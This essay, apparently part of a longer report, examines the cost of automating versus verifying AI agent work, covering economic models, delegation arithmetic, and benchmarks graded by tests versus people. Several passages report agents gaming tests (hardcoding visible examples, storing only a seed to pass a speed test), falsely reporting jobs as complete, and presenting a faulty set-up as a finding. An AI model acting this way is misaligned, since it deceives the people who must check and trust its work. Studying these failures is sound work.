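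Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the fixed wage, since it changes a model only in response to differences in reward. A company can still restrict what an agent does, for example by letting it draft letters but not send them. It can also apply the advice on job design. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and give the rest to somebody else. In the finance department, agents would check the invoice totals and people would continue to deal with the difficult customers.

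### Easy and hard tasks in Acemoglu's forecast

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a similar distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks for AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper published in a journal in 2025. According to MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, an easy-to-learn task has a direct link between action and outcome, and success is easy to measure. A hard-to-learn task, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, depends on many details of context and has no objective outcome measure to learn from.

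Acemoglu's forecast combined the share of tasks that AI would affect with the average cost saving on each. It came to an increase of at most 0.66% over ten years in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Allowing for hard tasks lowered the figure by only about a fifth, to less than 0.53%, so the forecast was low mostly because Acemoglu expected AI to affect few tasks and to save modest amounts on them. MIT Sloan gives the corresponding increase in GDP as about 1.1%, or 1.8% at most.

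*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, puts Acemoglu's productivity forecast at about 0.06% a year and contrasts it with the immense effects that many others predict, including other academic economists. The forecast relied on estimates available in 2024 of how widely AI could be used and how much it would save. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest, though the distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better.

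A task without an outcome measure is hard to train AI on and hard for a company to check. Acemoglu stressed the training problem, so he expected AI to change hard tasks slowly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) stress the checking problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect agents to do such tasks anyway, without anybody knowing how well.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

In the model of Catalini and colleagues, every task has two costs. One is the cost of having an agent do it:

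cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × (public knowledge + private knowledge))

Complexity here is roughly the number of things someone would have to measure to know the right answer. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. Private knowledge, such as a company's archive of past disputes, also lowers the cost, and matters most for complex tasks that public knowledge does not cover.

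The other is the cost of finding out whether the result is right:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 5. If the result of a task becomes clear within an hour, verifying it costs 100 × 1 ÷ 5, or $20. If the result takes a working year of 2,000 hours to become clear, verifying it costs $40,000. Catalini and colleagues interpret this cost as the price of being responsible for a result while nobody knows whether it is good, so the $40,000 doesn't mean that the expert spends 400 hours reviewing the work.

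More experience makes an expert faster at checking work but also more expensive. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much and needs a quarter of the time, so each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this a "verification cost disease".

The model then sorts tasks by comparing the two costs with two limits, the wage of a person who could do the task and the verification budget, which is the most anyone would pay to check it. This gives four quantities:

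- Agent measurability is the share of tasks whose cost to automate is below the wage.
- Human measurability is the share of tasks whose cost to verify is below the verification budget.
- The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.
- The measurability gap is agent measurability minus human measurability.

The two limits also divide work into four zones. The examples in the table are invented.

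| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Repairing the invoice function, with old invoices as tests |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing to late payers, who may not leave until a year later |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Fetching unpaid goods back from a customer's warehouse |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Judging, after meeting the owner, whether a struggling customer deserves a year's credit |

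As computing power grows, more tasks move into the two zones where automation is cheap, but human experience does not grow with it and may shrink. Catalini and colleagues argue that experts learn their trade by doing routine work, so companies that automate that work will later have fewer people who can check the agents. Experts also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data. The runaway risk zone should therefore grow.

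### Problems with the measurability gap

The gap is the difference between the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and the share that people can affordably check. It does not measure whether these are the same tasks. Suppose agents can cheaply do five of ten tasks, and people can affordably check only the other five. Both shares are 0.5, so the gap is zero, even though people cannot affordably check any of the tasks that agents can do cheaply.

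Catalini and colleagues concede that the gap can even be negative, and they name a better measure of the risk, agent measurability minus the verifiable share. This gives the correct value, 0.5, in the ten-task example. But they still use the gap in their equation for how well agents stay aligned with what people want. Under that equation, alignment will eventually become perfect if the gap is zero and there is any human oversight. They argue that the two measures converge as computing power grows without limit and agents can do every task, but the measures can differ a lot before then.

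Part of the thesis is true by definition, because the model limits human oversight to what nobody can yet measure. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a unit test replaces a reviewer, the model counts it as execution. Oversight therefore remains scarce human work however many checks companies automate. It is still unknown how much work will stay hard to check, and for how long.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) has a version that is easier to test, predicting that cheaper agents will have less effect on how companies buy services where the output is expensive to check. Better evaluation tools should shrink this difference if checking is expensive only because nobody has invested in such tools, but they should help less if it is expensive because the work needs professional judgement.

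Catalini and colleagues draw their evidence from other people's research. They note that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. They also cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports another of their figures, that the success rate of AI coding tools on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in one year. These figures are consistent with their argument, but none of them measures the cost of checking. Fewer junior jobs might lead to worse checking in ten years, but nobody has observed that yet.

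Catalini also told Murray about the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand. An agent that slowly drives away good customers would better illustrate the danger in the model, because the flash crash was obvious within minutes.

*When AI Makes Execution Cheap, Verification Captures the Value*, a commentary on the paper, calls the model a "disciplined scenario engine" but objects that it assumes, rather than shows, that human checking will stay expensive. The paper's thesis would weaken if checking work became cheaper as fast as doing it, or if automatic checkers made different mistakes from the agents they check. MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) goes further than the paper by describing the time a person needs for checking as "fixed by biology". The paper itself recommends monitoring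 tools and simulated practice because they would make checking cheaper.

Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker similar to the agent will share the agent's blind spots, so that measured quality rises while real quality falls. They assume this effect is large but don't estimate it. *VeriHarness* (2026) is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this warning, since it raises scores on long tasks by having a model check its own work claim by claim against evidence. The method starts from ten attempts at each task, so it takes extra compute.

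Another weakness of the four zones is that the model compares each cost with its own limit without adding the costs together. If a person costs $40, the agent $20 and the check $30, and the verification budget is $35, the task counts as safe automation even though the agent and the check together cost $50, which is more than the person. The zones also don't depend on how often the agent is wrong, which is one of the first things a company would want to know.

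### What delegation costs per case

Suppose a person handles a case for $40 and makes no mistakes. An agent does it for $1 but gets some cases wrong, and each error that nobody catches costs the company $200. If a check catches an error, a person redoes the case for $40. The average cost of a case is then:

cost = agent + check + error rate × (share caught × $40 + share missed × $200)

The company can skip checking, run an automatic test that costs $0.10 and catches 95% of errors, or pay an expert $25 for a review that catches 60%. For simplicity, this example assumes that neither check rejects good work. A caught error costs $40 and a missed one costs $200. With an error rate of 10%, the expected cost per task using the test is $1 + $0.10 + 0.1 × (0.95 × $40 + 0.05 × $200), or $5.90.

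| Method | Cost at 10% errors | Cost at 25% errors | Cheaper than a person if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $40.00 | $40.00 | – |
| Agent, no check | $21.00 | $51.00 | 19.5% |
| Agent, automatic test | $5.90 | $13.10 | 81% |
| Agent, expert review | $36.40 | $52.00 | 13.5% |

The test saves money directly, and with it the company hardly needs to know the error rate, because the agent is the better choice whether it fails in 1% of cases or in 80%. Without a test, the same agent is well worth using at a 10% error rate but not at 25%. A company could therefore be right to use an agent for checkable work and refuse it for judged work, even if its error rate is the same in both.

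Reviewing every case is never the cheapest method here, because skipping the review costs less when errors are rare and having a person do the work costs less when they are common. Review would have to cost less than about $19 per case to be the cheapest method at even one error rate. That limit never rises above about $23, however expensive errors are. A model judge could review a case for far less, but the share of errors it would catch is uncertain and may fall as agents learn to produce work it approves.

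In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a general version of this problem in which a worker chooses how often to use AI and how carefully to check it. Caught errors go back to the worker, as in the example. Because the benefit is proportional to the number of cases delegated, the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. In the example without a check, a company should give the agent every case at an error rate of 19% and none at 20%. Small changes in an agent's quality, or in a worker's skill at spotting errors, can therefore abruptly change how people work.

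The example leaves out the work of explaining what the company wants. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats this work as the main limit. In its model, human effort grows with the new decisions a task contains. An automatic check doesn't remove those decisions, because knowing whether an answer is right "does not help you know what the correct output is". If a 100-hour project needs 20 hours of new decisions and 10 hours of review, a perfect check saves at most the 10 hours of review.

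Catalini and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that a task can be safe to automate even if nobody could specify it fully, as long as someone can verify the outcome. They have in mind protein folding and mathematical proofs, where the goal is clear from the start. Deciding how to treat late payers is different, because the sales manager and the credit controller must first agree on what they want. If the process recurs thousands of times, though, the company can spread the effort of reaching that agreement over all the cases.

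### How many cases a company must review

Although reviewing every case is a waste of money in the example, reviewing a sample can pay, because it shows the company whether to use the agent or a person. Suppose the error rate is either 10% or 25%, and the company wants at most a 5% chance of choosing the wrong one, whichever is true. A standard approximation for the number of cases is:

n = [1.645 × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q))) ÷ (q − p)]²

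Here p and q are the two rates, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. For rates of 10% and 25%, n is about 65. Distinguishing 17% from 22% would take about 675 cases, but the wrong choice would then cost only $5 a case.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every error. The expert in the example misses 40% of errors, and real reviewers may also reject good work.

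| Reviewer | Cases rejected if 10% are wrong | Cases rejected if 25% are wrong | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10% | 25% | about 65 |
| Misses 40% of errors | 6% | 15% | about 120 |
| Also rejects 10% of good cases | 15% | 22.5% | about 290 |

Reviewers who make such mistakes will often disagree, but the disagreement can look minor. If the true error rate is 10% and two reviewers of the last kind judge independently, they give the same verdict on 79% of cases, mostly because both accept most cases. Chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.18.

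At $25 each, 290 reviews cost $7,250. A company with 10,000 cases a year can easily afford that, since using the agent unchecked would save it $190,000 a year at a 10% error rate but lose it $110,000 at 25%. A company with 300 cases a year would have to review nearly all of them.

A larger sample doesn't help if the company doesn't know how good its reviewers are. Suppose they reject 15% of the agent's work and miss 40% of its errors. If they never reject good work, the true error rate is 25%, and the company should keep using people. If they reject 10% of good work, the true error rate is 10%, and the company should use the agent. Reviewing more cases wouldn't help the company tell which is true, because the rejection rate is 15% in both.

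The company could test its reviewers by giving them cases with known answers. This is easy for invoice totals. For late payers there are few known answers, and there may be none if the reviewers disagree because they want different things. The best economic argument for the deployment claim is that ambiguous quality makes errors expensive to find and can also make the error rate impossible to work out from the reviews.

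Delay adds to the problem. A company can try an agent on 65 late payers at once, but if it takes a year to see which customers leave, it will learn the error rate of last year's agent. Audits of calibration have a similar limit. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. According to *The Verification Tax* (2026), a calibration audit expires after a time equal to the tolerated error divided by the speed at which the system drifts. If a company tolerates 2 percentage points of error and the system drifts by half a point a month, the audit stays valid for four months. Estimated lifetimes range from months in medical AI to hours in financial trading.

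### Acting without knowing the error rate

If a company can't find out the agent's error rate but thinks 10% and 25% are equally likely, the unchecked agent costs an average of $36 a case, compared with $40 for a person. A company that cares only about the average should use the agent without checks. It should keep the person if it worries more about the higher error rate, or if an undetected error costs $250 instead of $200. Two companies that are equally unsure of the error rate can therefore choose differently, so you can't tell from either choice alone whether the agent is good.

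Both companies would benefit from knowing the rate. A company that could always pick the cheaper method would pay $21 a case half of the time and $40 the other half, or $30.50 on average. Knowing the rate would therefore save an average of $5.50 a case, which would cover the cost of 290 reviews after about 1,300 cases. Large companies with usable reviewers have a good reason to measure their agents. If they don't, poor management may explain this better than the nature of the work.

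Another explanation is that somebody else pays for the errors. Suppose the company bears only $50 of the $200 cost of an error and customers bear the rest. Even with 25% errors, the unchecked agent costs the company $13.50 a case, and it stays cheaper than a person until the error rate reaches 78%. An expert review would be pointless for the company, because catching an error saves it $50 but redoing the case costs $40. Catalini and colleagues find the same effect in their model, where a company's spending on verification collapses as its liability for failures approaches zero. They recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, and expect companies to pay for expert checks mainly where failure is expensive for them, as in health care and finance.

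The same conflict can arise inside a company. In the main numerical example of Huang and colleagues, a worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and also loses 0.3 points for each point of effort the worker puts in. If doing the task by hand takes 2 points of effort and using the AI takes none, the worker averages 2.5 points by hand and 3.1 by passing on the AI's answer unchecked. The employer averages 6.9 points from the manual work but only 4.9 from the unchecked answer. A worker who is bad at spotting errors will therefore choose the AI, even if the worker isn't lazy and judges the AI's accuracy correctly.

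Competition can make this worse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls the extra time and money spent on checking a "reliability premium", which agents competing on price and speed have a reason to avoid. It proposes mandatory checks for some kinds of work, such as financial transactions. Such checks need not cover every case. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) shows that, in some settings, random inspection of delegated work leaves the client better off than a fixed rule for when to inspect.

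## Software work graded by tests and by people

Comparing programming directly with office work can't show why agents do better at one, because the two differ in too many ways. In software, though, researchers can keep the work the same and change only the grader. They run automatic tests on a piece of code, then ask a person whether the same code is good enough to use. If the code passes the tests but the person rejects it, programming being easier than business can't explain the difference, because both grades are for the same work.

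Open-source projects suit this comparison because anyone can read their code and propose a change, called a pull request. The maintainers, who are responsible for the code, then merge the change or send it back.

### Tests and maintainers on the same code

METR's *Research Update* (2025) was an early comparison of the two kinds of grading. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found in a trial that AI tools slowed experienced developers down, which was hard to reconcile with high benchmark scores. It gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each task had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed all of the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

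| Problem, from METR's 2025 review | Pull requests that failed the tests (11) | Pull requests that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a pull request mergeable, and 26 minutes if the pull request had passed the tests. The original developers had spent 1.3 hours on the average task, so even the attempts that passed the tests left about a third of the work undone.

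Three of the four passing pull requests had formatting and type errors, which a program can find in seconds. Part of the gap therefore came from easily checked standards that the tests didn't cover. The sample was tiny, the model is now very old, and the reviewers weren't the projects' own maintainers.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with four active maintainers from three projects, who reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a part of SWE-bench that people had screened for unfair tests. Five models wrote the code, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from an AI.

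Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so that 100% means doing as well as the human changes. The agents' merge rate was 35 percentage points below their test score before this correction and 24 points below after it. Together, these gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, while the maintainers would have merged their code on about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

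The correction treats every rejected human change as a reviewer's mistake, but some rejections may reflect standards that have risen since the project merged the change. The human authors had also usually been able to revise their work after comments. The gap varied by project, with 18 points at scikit-learn and 43 at pytest. When success was judged by tests, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half of the time on tasks that would take a person about 50 minutes. When maintainers judged success, the estimate was about 8 minutes.

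The maintainers rejected some code that had passed the tests because it didn't solve the problem or broke something else, which means the tests had missed a real fault. Other code worked, but they rejected it because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the second kind of rejection shows a difference between checking whether code works and judging its quality.

Agents also improved at the part of the work that tests don't measure. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. It is unclear whether this progress is slower than progress on tests. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year, but the difference is not statistically significant among the models that were the best of their time.

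METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no reviewer comments, and METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems.

### Why so few assignments are complete

Newer agents did far worse when they had to find out what to build as well as build it. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models on 101 programming assignments. Each assignment uses a different real codebase and places the agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what it needs. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a German news report, the agent starts with a handover note of about 200 words, and the important requirements are spread across an average of six colleagues. The agent has to question them, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and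 hand it over.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did best. Both passed about 63% of the tests that fail on the old code and pass on a correct solution, but they completed only 7 and 8 of the 101 assignments, respectively.

Hidden tests decided every score and no person judged the code's quality, so the low completion rate doesn't measure how well agents do on work graded by people. The all-or-nothing scoring and the scattered requirements could each help explain the low rate.

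Under all-or-nothing scoring, an agent can meet most of the requirements and still fail most assignments. If it meets each of six requirements 63% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all six in 0.63⁶, or about 6%, of assignments. The payments company Stripe found a similar pattern when it tested agents on payment software. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports an average score of 78.1%, although only 29.4% of the attempts passed every required check. The strict score can be the right one for a company, since a billing system that handles five of six cases correctly still sends out wrong invoices. But that score is a poor measure of how much work the agent saves.

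Scattering the requirements among colleagues also lowered test scores. Claude Opus 5.5 put 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents did not ask again when a colleague put off answering. The effect of such hidden knowledge is usually harder to measure, but Xuan measured it here by giving two models all the requirements at the start. They passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but did not complete any more assignments.

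That result is surprising if the missed requirements are independent. In the six-requirement example, raising the success rate on each requirement from 63% to 79% should raise completion from 6% to 24%. So few assignments were completed to begin with that a small improvement could have gone unnoticed, but a fourfold one would have shown up. Since completion didn't change, nearly every assignment must have contained something the agents got wrong even when they knew what was required. They left some requirements half implemented, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests.

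*Take It From Here* (2026) reports similar figures for agents that take over a project halfway through. GPT-6 Astra fully delivered 4 of 37 requested changes when it had the whole project history, and 2 when the researchers filtered the history down to what seemed relevant. The numbers are too small to show that filtering did harm, but there is no sign that a tidier set of documents would have solved the problem.

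Some agents score higher in other simulated companies. In *ORGWorld*, Wong (2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated days of ordinary company work, each with nine business systems and 15 colleagues. Scoring was again strict, with programs counting a day as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger model than Opus 5.5, solved 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the models solved fewer than 20%. The comparison with SWE-CoWork is loose because the tasks and leading models differ, but it suggests that programming isn't always easier for agents than office work when programs check both.

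### What an agent demonstrates and what it delivers

Passing a test is weaker evidence if the agent could practise on it. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 25 jobs building other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. Ten jobs were to build an agent from scratch, ten were to add features to an existing one, and five were to raise an existing agent's score on a benchmark.

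For the building and feature jobs, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases, on which it could test its work as it went. The researchers then froze the result and ran it on six new cases, which also covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out. A result that did not run scored zero, and a model judge marked the rest from 0 to 100 against a rubric.

Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the new cases. One of them had the two examples written into its code. In one benchmark job, a coding agent added keyword rules that sent each task to a ready-made plan for the kinds of task it had seen. The rules raised the score by 59 points on the visible cases and lowered it by 15 on the new ones.

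No coding agent averaged more than 19.1 on building or 31.6 on adding features. These levels are probably out of date, because the five models tested did not include the strongest current ones. Scores can also vary widely between runs. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did one job three times and scored 33, 33 and 91. The difference between visible and new cases is more reliable. When the researchers repeated all ten building jobs with more time for each case, scores were higher on the visible cases than on the new ones in every job, averaging 70.3 against 31.5.

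More than half of the newly built agents' runs on new cases failed outright, mostly by crashing or running out of time. Reading the code would not have helped a customer much in predicting these failures. A model judge that reviewed the code without running it gave an average of 44.2 points to code that later scored zero and 45.8 to the rest, excluding code from the weakest builder. One agent for documenting software ran without errors on every new case and reported that it had finished, but it left four of its five required sections empty each time.

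The coding agents' own reports were a better guide, but they were not always accurate. Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports with the records of the work and found that 9 contained a claim the records contradicted. In each of these, the agent said that the job was complete. The records contradicted none of the reports in which an agent admitted a partial failure, so a company can trust an agent more when it reports missing work than when it reports that the job is complete.

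### The requirement gap and the model gap

Code can pass every test and still be useless. Krentsel, Stoica and others at UC Berkeley give an example from their own research in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). An AI system was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request.

The speed test filled the store with values that a formula had generated from a single number, the seed. The AI system wrote a version that stored only the seed and recalculated each value when the test requested it. This version passed every correctness test and handled about six times as many requests. It was faster because it no longer stored the data, so it would have lost a real customer's records.

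Krentsel and colleagues describe development as a loop. A developer or an agent revises a program P until an evaluator E, such as a set of tests, accepts it:

E(P, R, M) = pass

R is the list of written requirements, and M, the model, is a description of the conditions in which the program will run. R only approximates what people want, and the difference is called the requirement gap. In the example, nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever values it receives, because it seemed too obvious to mention. M only approximates the real conditions, and that difference is called the model gap. In the example, the test values followed a formula, which real values don't.

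Unpredictable test values would have exposed this particular shortcut but left the written requirements incomplete. A better requirement would have forbidden the shortcut, but the tests would still have used unrealistic data. There is also an evaluation gap, where a program breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions and the tests fail to notice. All three can occur in the repair of an invoice function:

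| Gap | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Requirement gap | Nobody wrote that the total must match the lines printed on the invoice |
| Model gap | All the old invoices are in euros, and the company starts selling in Swiss francs |
| Evaluation gap | The rules cover credit notes larger than the invoice, but no test contains one |

A mathematical proof that the program meets its requirements can close the evaluation gap but not the other two, because it takes the requirements and the assumed conditions as given. A passed test shows even less, only that the program behaved as required in the cases the test covered.

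How much this matters depends on the task. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255, has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and one formula gives the right answer for all of them. Both gaps can therefore be closed completely for correct addition, though not for the circuit's power consumption or its behaviour when it overheats. Formal mathematics is similar, since a proof has no outside conditions to get wrong. Krentsel and colleagues use this difference to question whether fast progress in mathematics will carry over to tasks in a changing world just because those tasks have tests. Ordinary software lies somewhere in between, but a test score alone can make it seem closer to mathematics than it is.

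### Better tests and clarifying questions

A natural reply is that people can write better tests and agents can ask better questions. There is good evidence that both help.

The Berkeley key-value store, described in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), is an example. The system behind it includes an adversarial auditor, which searches for ways a program could pass the tests without doing the job and turns them into new tests. The system built a store for each of 18 combinations of workload and memory. Every store passed the original and added tests and beat the best existing product, by up to 4.6 times. Claude Code on its own either exploited the tests or produced stores that were 1.3 to 5.4 times slower. The system also had other advantages, such as a shared memory, so the auditor may not account for the whole difference.

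Outside checks help even when they give very little information. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake, and reviewing the code did not help them find such mistakes. When an outside check showed that an agent's work was wrong and the agent could try one repair, completion of the chains rose from 51% to 59%. Repairing a mistake also stopped it from harming later requests.

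More visible cases don't always help. When Wang and colleagues increased the number from none to two, scores on new cases rose by 34 points for an agent that translates papers and by 29 for one that makes slides. Going from two to four didn't improve the translation agent's score and cut the slide agent's from 33.5 to 15.2. When they told the coding agent to write more test cases itself and run its work on them, the translation score rose from 39.2 to 48.9, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

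Tests can also become too strict. OpenAI points out in an analysis of coding benchmarks that developers usually write the tests in a pull request for one particular solution, so the tests may reject another that is just as good. In a small sample, METR found that tests had wrongly rejected valid code on only one of 27 issues. But the risk grows as people add tests for style and design, where several answers are acceptable. *SWE Atlas*, a newer benchmark, therefore uses programs to check whether the code works and rubrics to assess qualities such as maintainability. A model judge applies the rubrics, so training can again teach an agent to exploit the judge's errors.

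Clarifying questions address the requirement gap more directly. Krentsel and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents that asked questions before writing code made fewer mistakes. They suggest that an agent should ask when two reasonable readings of a requirement would lead to different behaviour, or when it meets a case unlike any that people have already decided. For example, an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should consult a person before paying its first refund of more than $1,000. The 16-point gain in *SWE-CoWork* suggests how much complete answers could help, but the unchanged completion rate shows that an agent can know every requirement and still fail to meet them all.

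Questions also depend on people knowing what they want, and many discover it only when they see a result they dislike. The conditions in which software runs also keep changing. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) therefore leaves the requirement gap to human approval and the model gap to evidence from the running system. For the invoice function, the accountants could review a sample of difficult invoices before approving the new version, which could then be used for a few customers while the old version still calculates the same totals. Any difference between the two totals would show the accountants which invoice to check, with little extra work.

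## How agents do on professional and office tasks

Most office work comes without tests, so somebody has to judge an agent's report or chart by the standard they would use for a colleague. The research institute Epoch AI has tried this on its own jobs. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the first attempt, in which one researcher gave ordinary work tasks to the best agents available in early 2026. The agents failed every task, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), whose *We tried to automate Epoch* reports on a larger trial that autumn.

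### Epoch's tests on its own work

In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks each, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch marked the results by hand against a rubric of what it expects from employees.

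Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. Epoch could hand the task over only to an agent that scored 100%, and Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

An agent that scores 65% usually saves much less than 65% of the work. Suppose a report takes an employee five hours, and the agent's version meets 13 of the 20 items on the rubric. The employee doesn't know which seven are wrong, so they have to check all 20. At 5 minutes per check and 20 minutes per repair, that takes 100 + 140 = 240 minutes, so the agent saves one hour out of five. The saving disappears if one of the seven is a decision that the rest of the report depends on.

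The missed items also tend to be the harder ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. They generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled with both.

One of the failures came from a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models can do. A program can easily count empty answers, but it takes judgement to see that so many of them point to a faulty set-up. A test would catch this mistake only if somebody had anticipated it.

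In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and had many examples of Epoch's style. It included so much information that the graphic was hard to read, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. However, the same model usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work and has removed the task from the test because agents can do it. This is sensible if the aim is to track the remaining work. The finding that no output was good enough therefore applies only to the tasks still on the list, not to all of Epoch's work.

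Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports average scores of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 82% for Claude Fable 5.2. Again no model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. The two leaders, Astra and Fable, score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, so the index did not predict their 17-point difference in office work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that letting them approve their own reports would be risky.

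### Tasks from seven companies

Epoch is a single small employer, and its work is unusual. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business. The tasks retain the difficulties of such requests, including loose wording, unstated constraints and information spread over several kinds of document. Results are scored using a combination of methods, such as reference answers, rubrics, model judges and automatic tests of user interfaces.

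Of 14 tested combinations of six models and four commercial products, the best was Claude Opus 4.6 in the product Claude Code, with 64.41 points out of 100. The same model scored only 53.45 in Codex, a competing product. The product determines which tools the model has, what instructions it gets and how it keeps track of a long job. Because changing the product alone made a difference of about 11 points, a poor result on an office task doesn't necessarily show a limit of the model, let alone of what training can achieve.

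Scores also varied by field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. Some of this variation may come from the marking, since the mix of methods differed between fields. All six models are now several generations old, so today's agents would probably score higher, but there is no reason to think the differences between products and fields have gone away.

### Program-graded tasks that agents fail

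If agents do well wherever a program can check the result, they should do well on *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark built with more than 250 industry experts. It covers over 1,000 computer-based tasks in 55 fields, such as turning a company's annual report into a structured table, laying out a circuit board, and working out legal fees from a billing register under the jurisdiction's rules. A program compares each result with a reference that the agent can't see, and no model is used as a judge.

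In the October version of the paper, common combinations of model and software, including weak ones, fully passed an average of less than 1% of tasks when only the hardest tier was counted. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, completing 56 of the 122 public tasks (45.9%). With partial credit, it scored 77.4%.

Companies don't always make clear which of these two measures they report. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's result on *Agents' Last Exam* as 59.3%. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an earlier leaderboard with 147 tasks, lists the same 59.3% as GPT-6 Astra's score with partial credit and gives its pass rate as 34.2%. Anyone who read OpenAI's figure as the share of tasks finished would overestimate that share by about 70%.

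The same announcement reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Programs can grade both benchmarks, so automatic grading alone can't explain why agents do well at mathematics and programming. One likely reason for the difference is that the agent can't run the final check while it is doing an office task. A coding agent can write a test, run it and read the error message, but an agent that misreads a rule about legal fees gets a plausible total and no sign of the mistake.

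Another likely reason is that developers had not yet trained models much on this kind of work. Wei's law predicts what training can achieve, so a model can still be bad at a checkable task until somebody trains it. On the November leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.3% of the tasks and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed 42.6%. That improvement fits the law, although it doesn't show that training on similar tasks was the cause.

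### Banking and law tasks that agents pass

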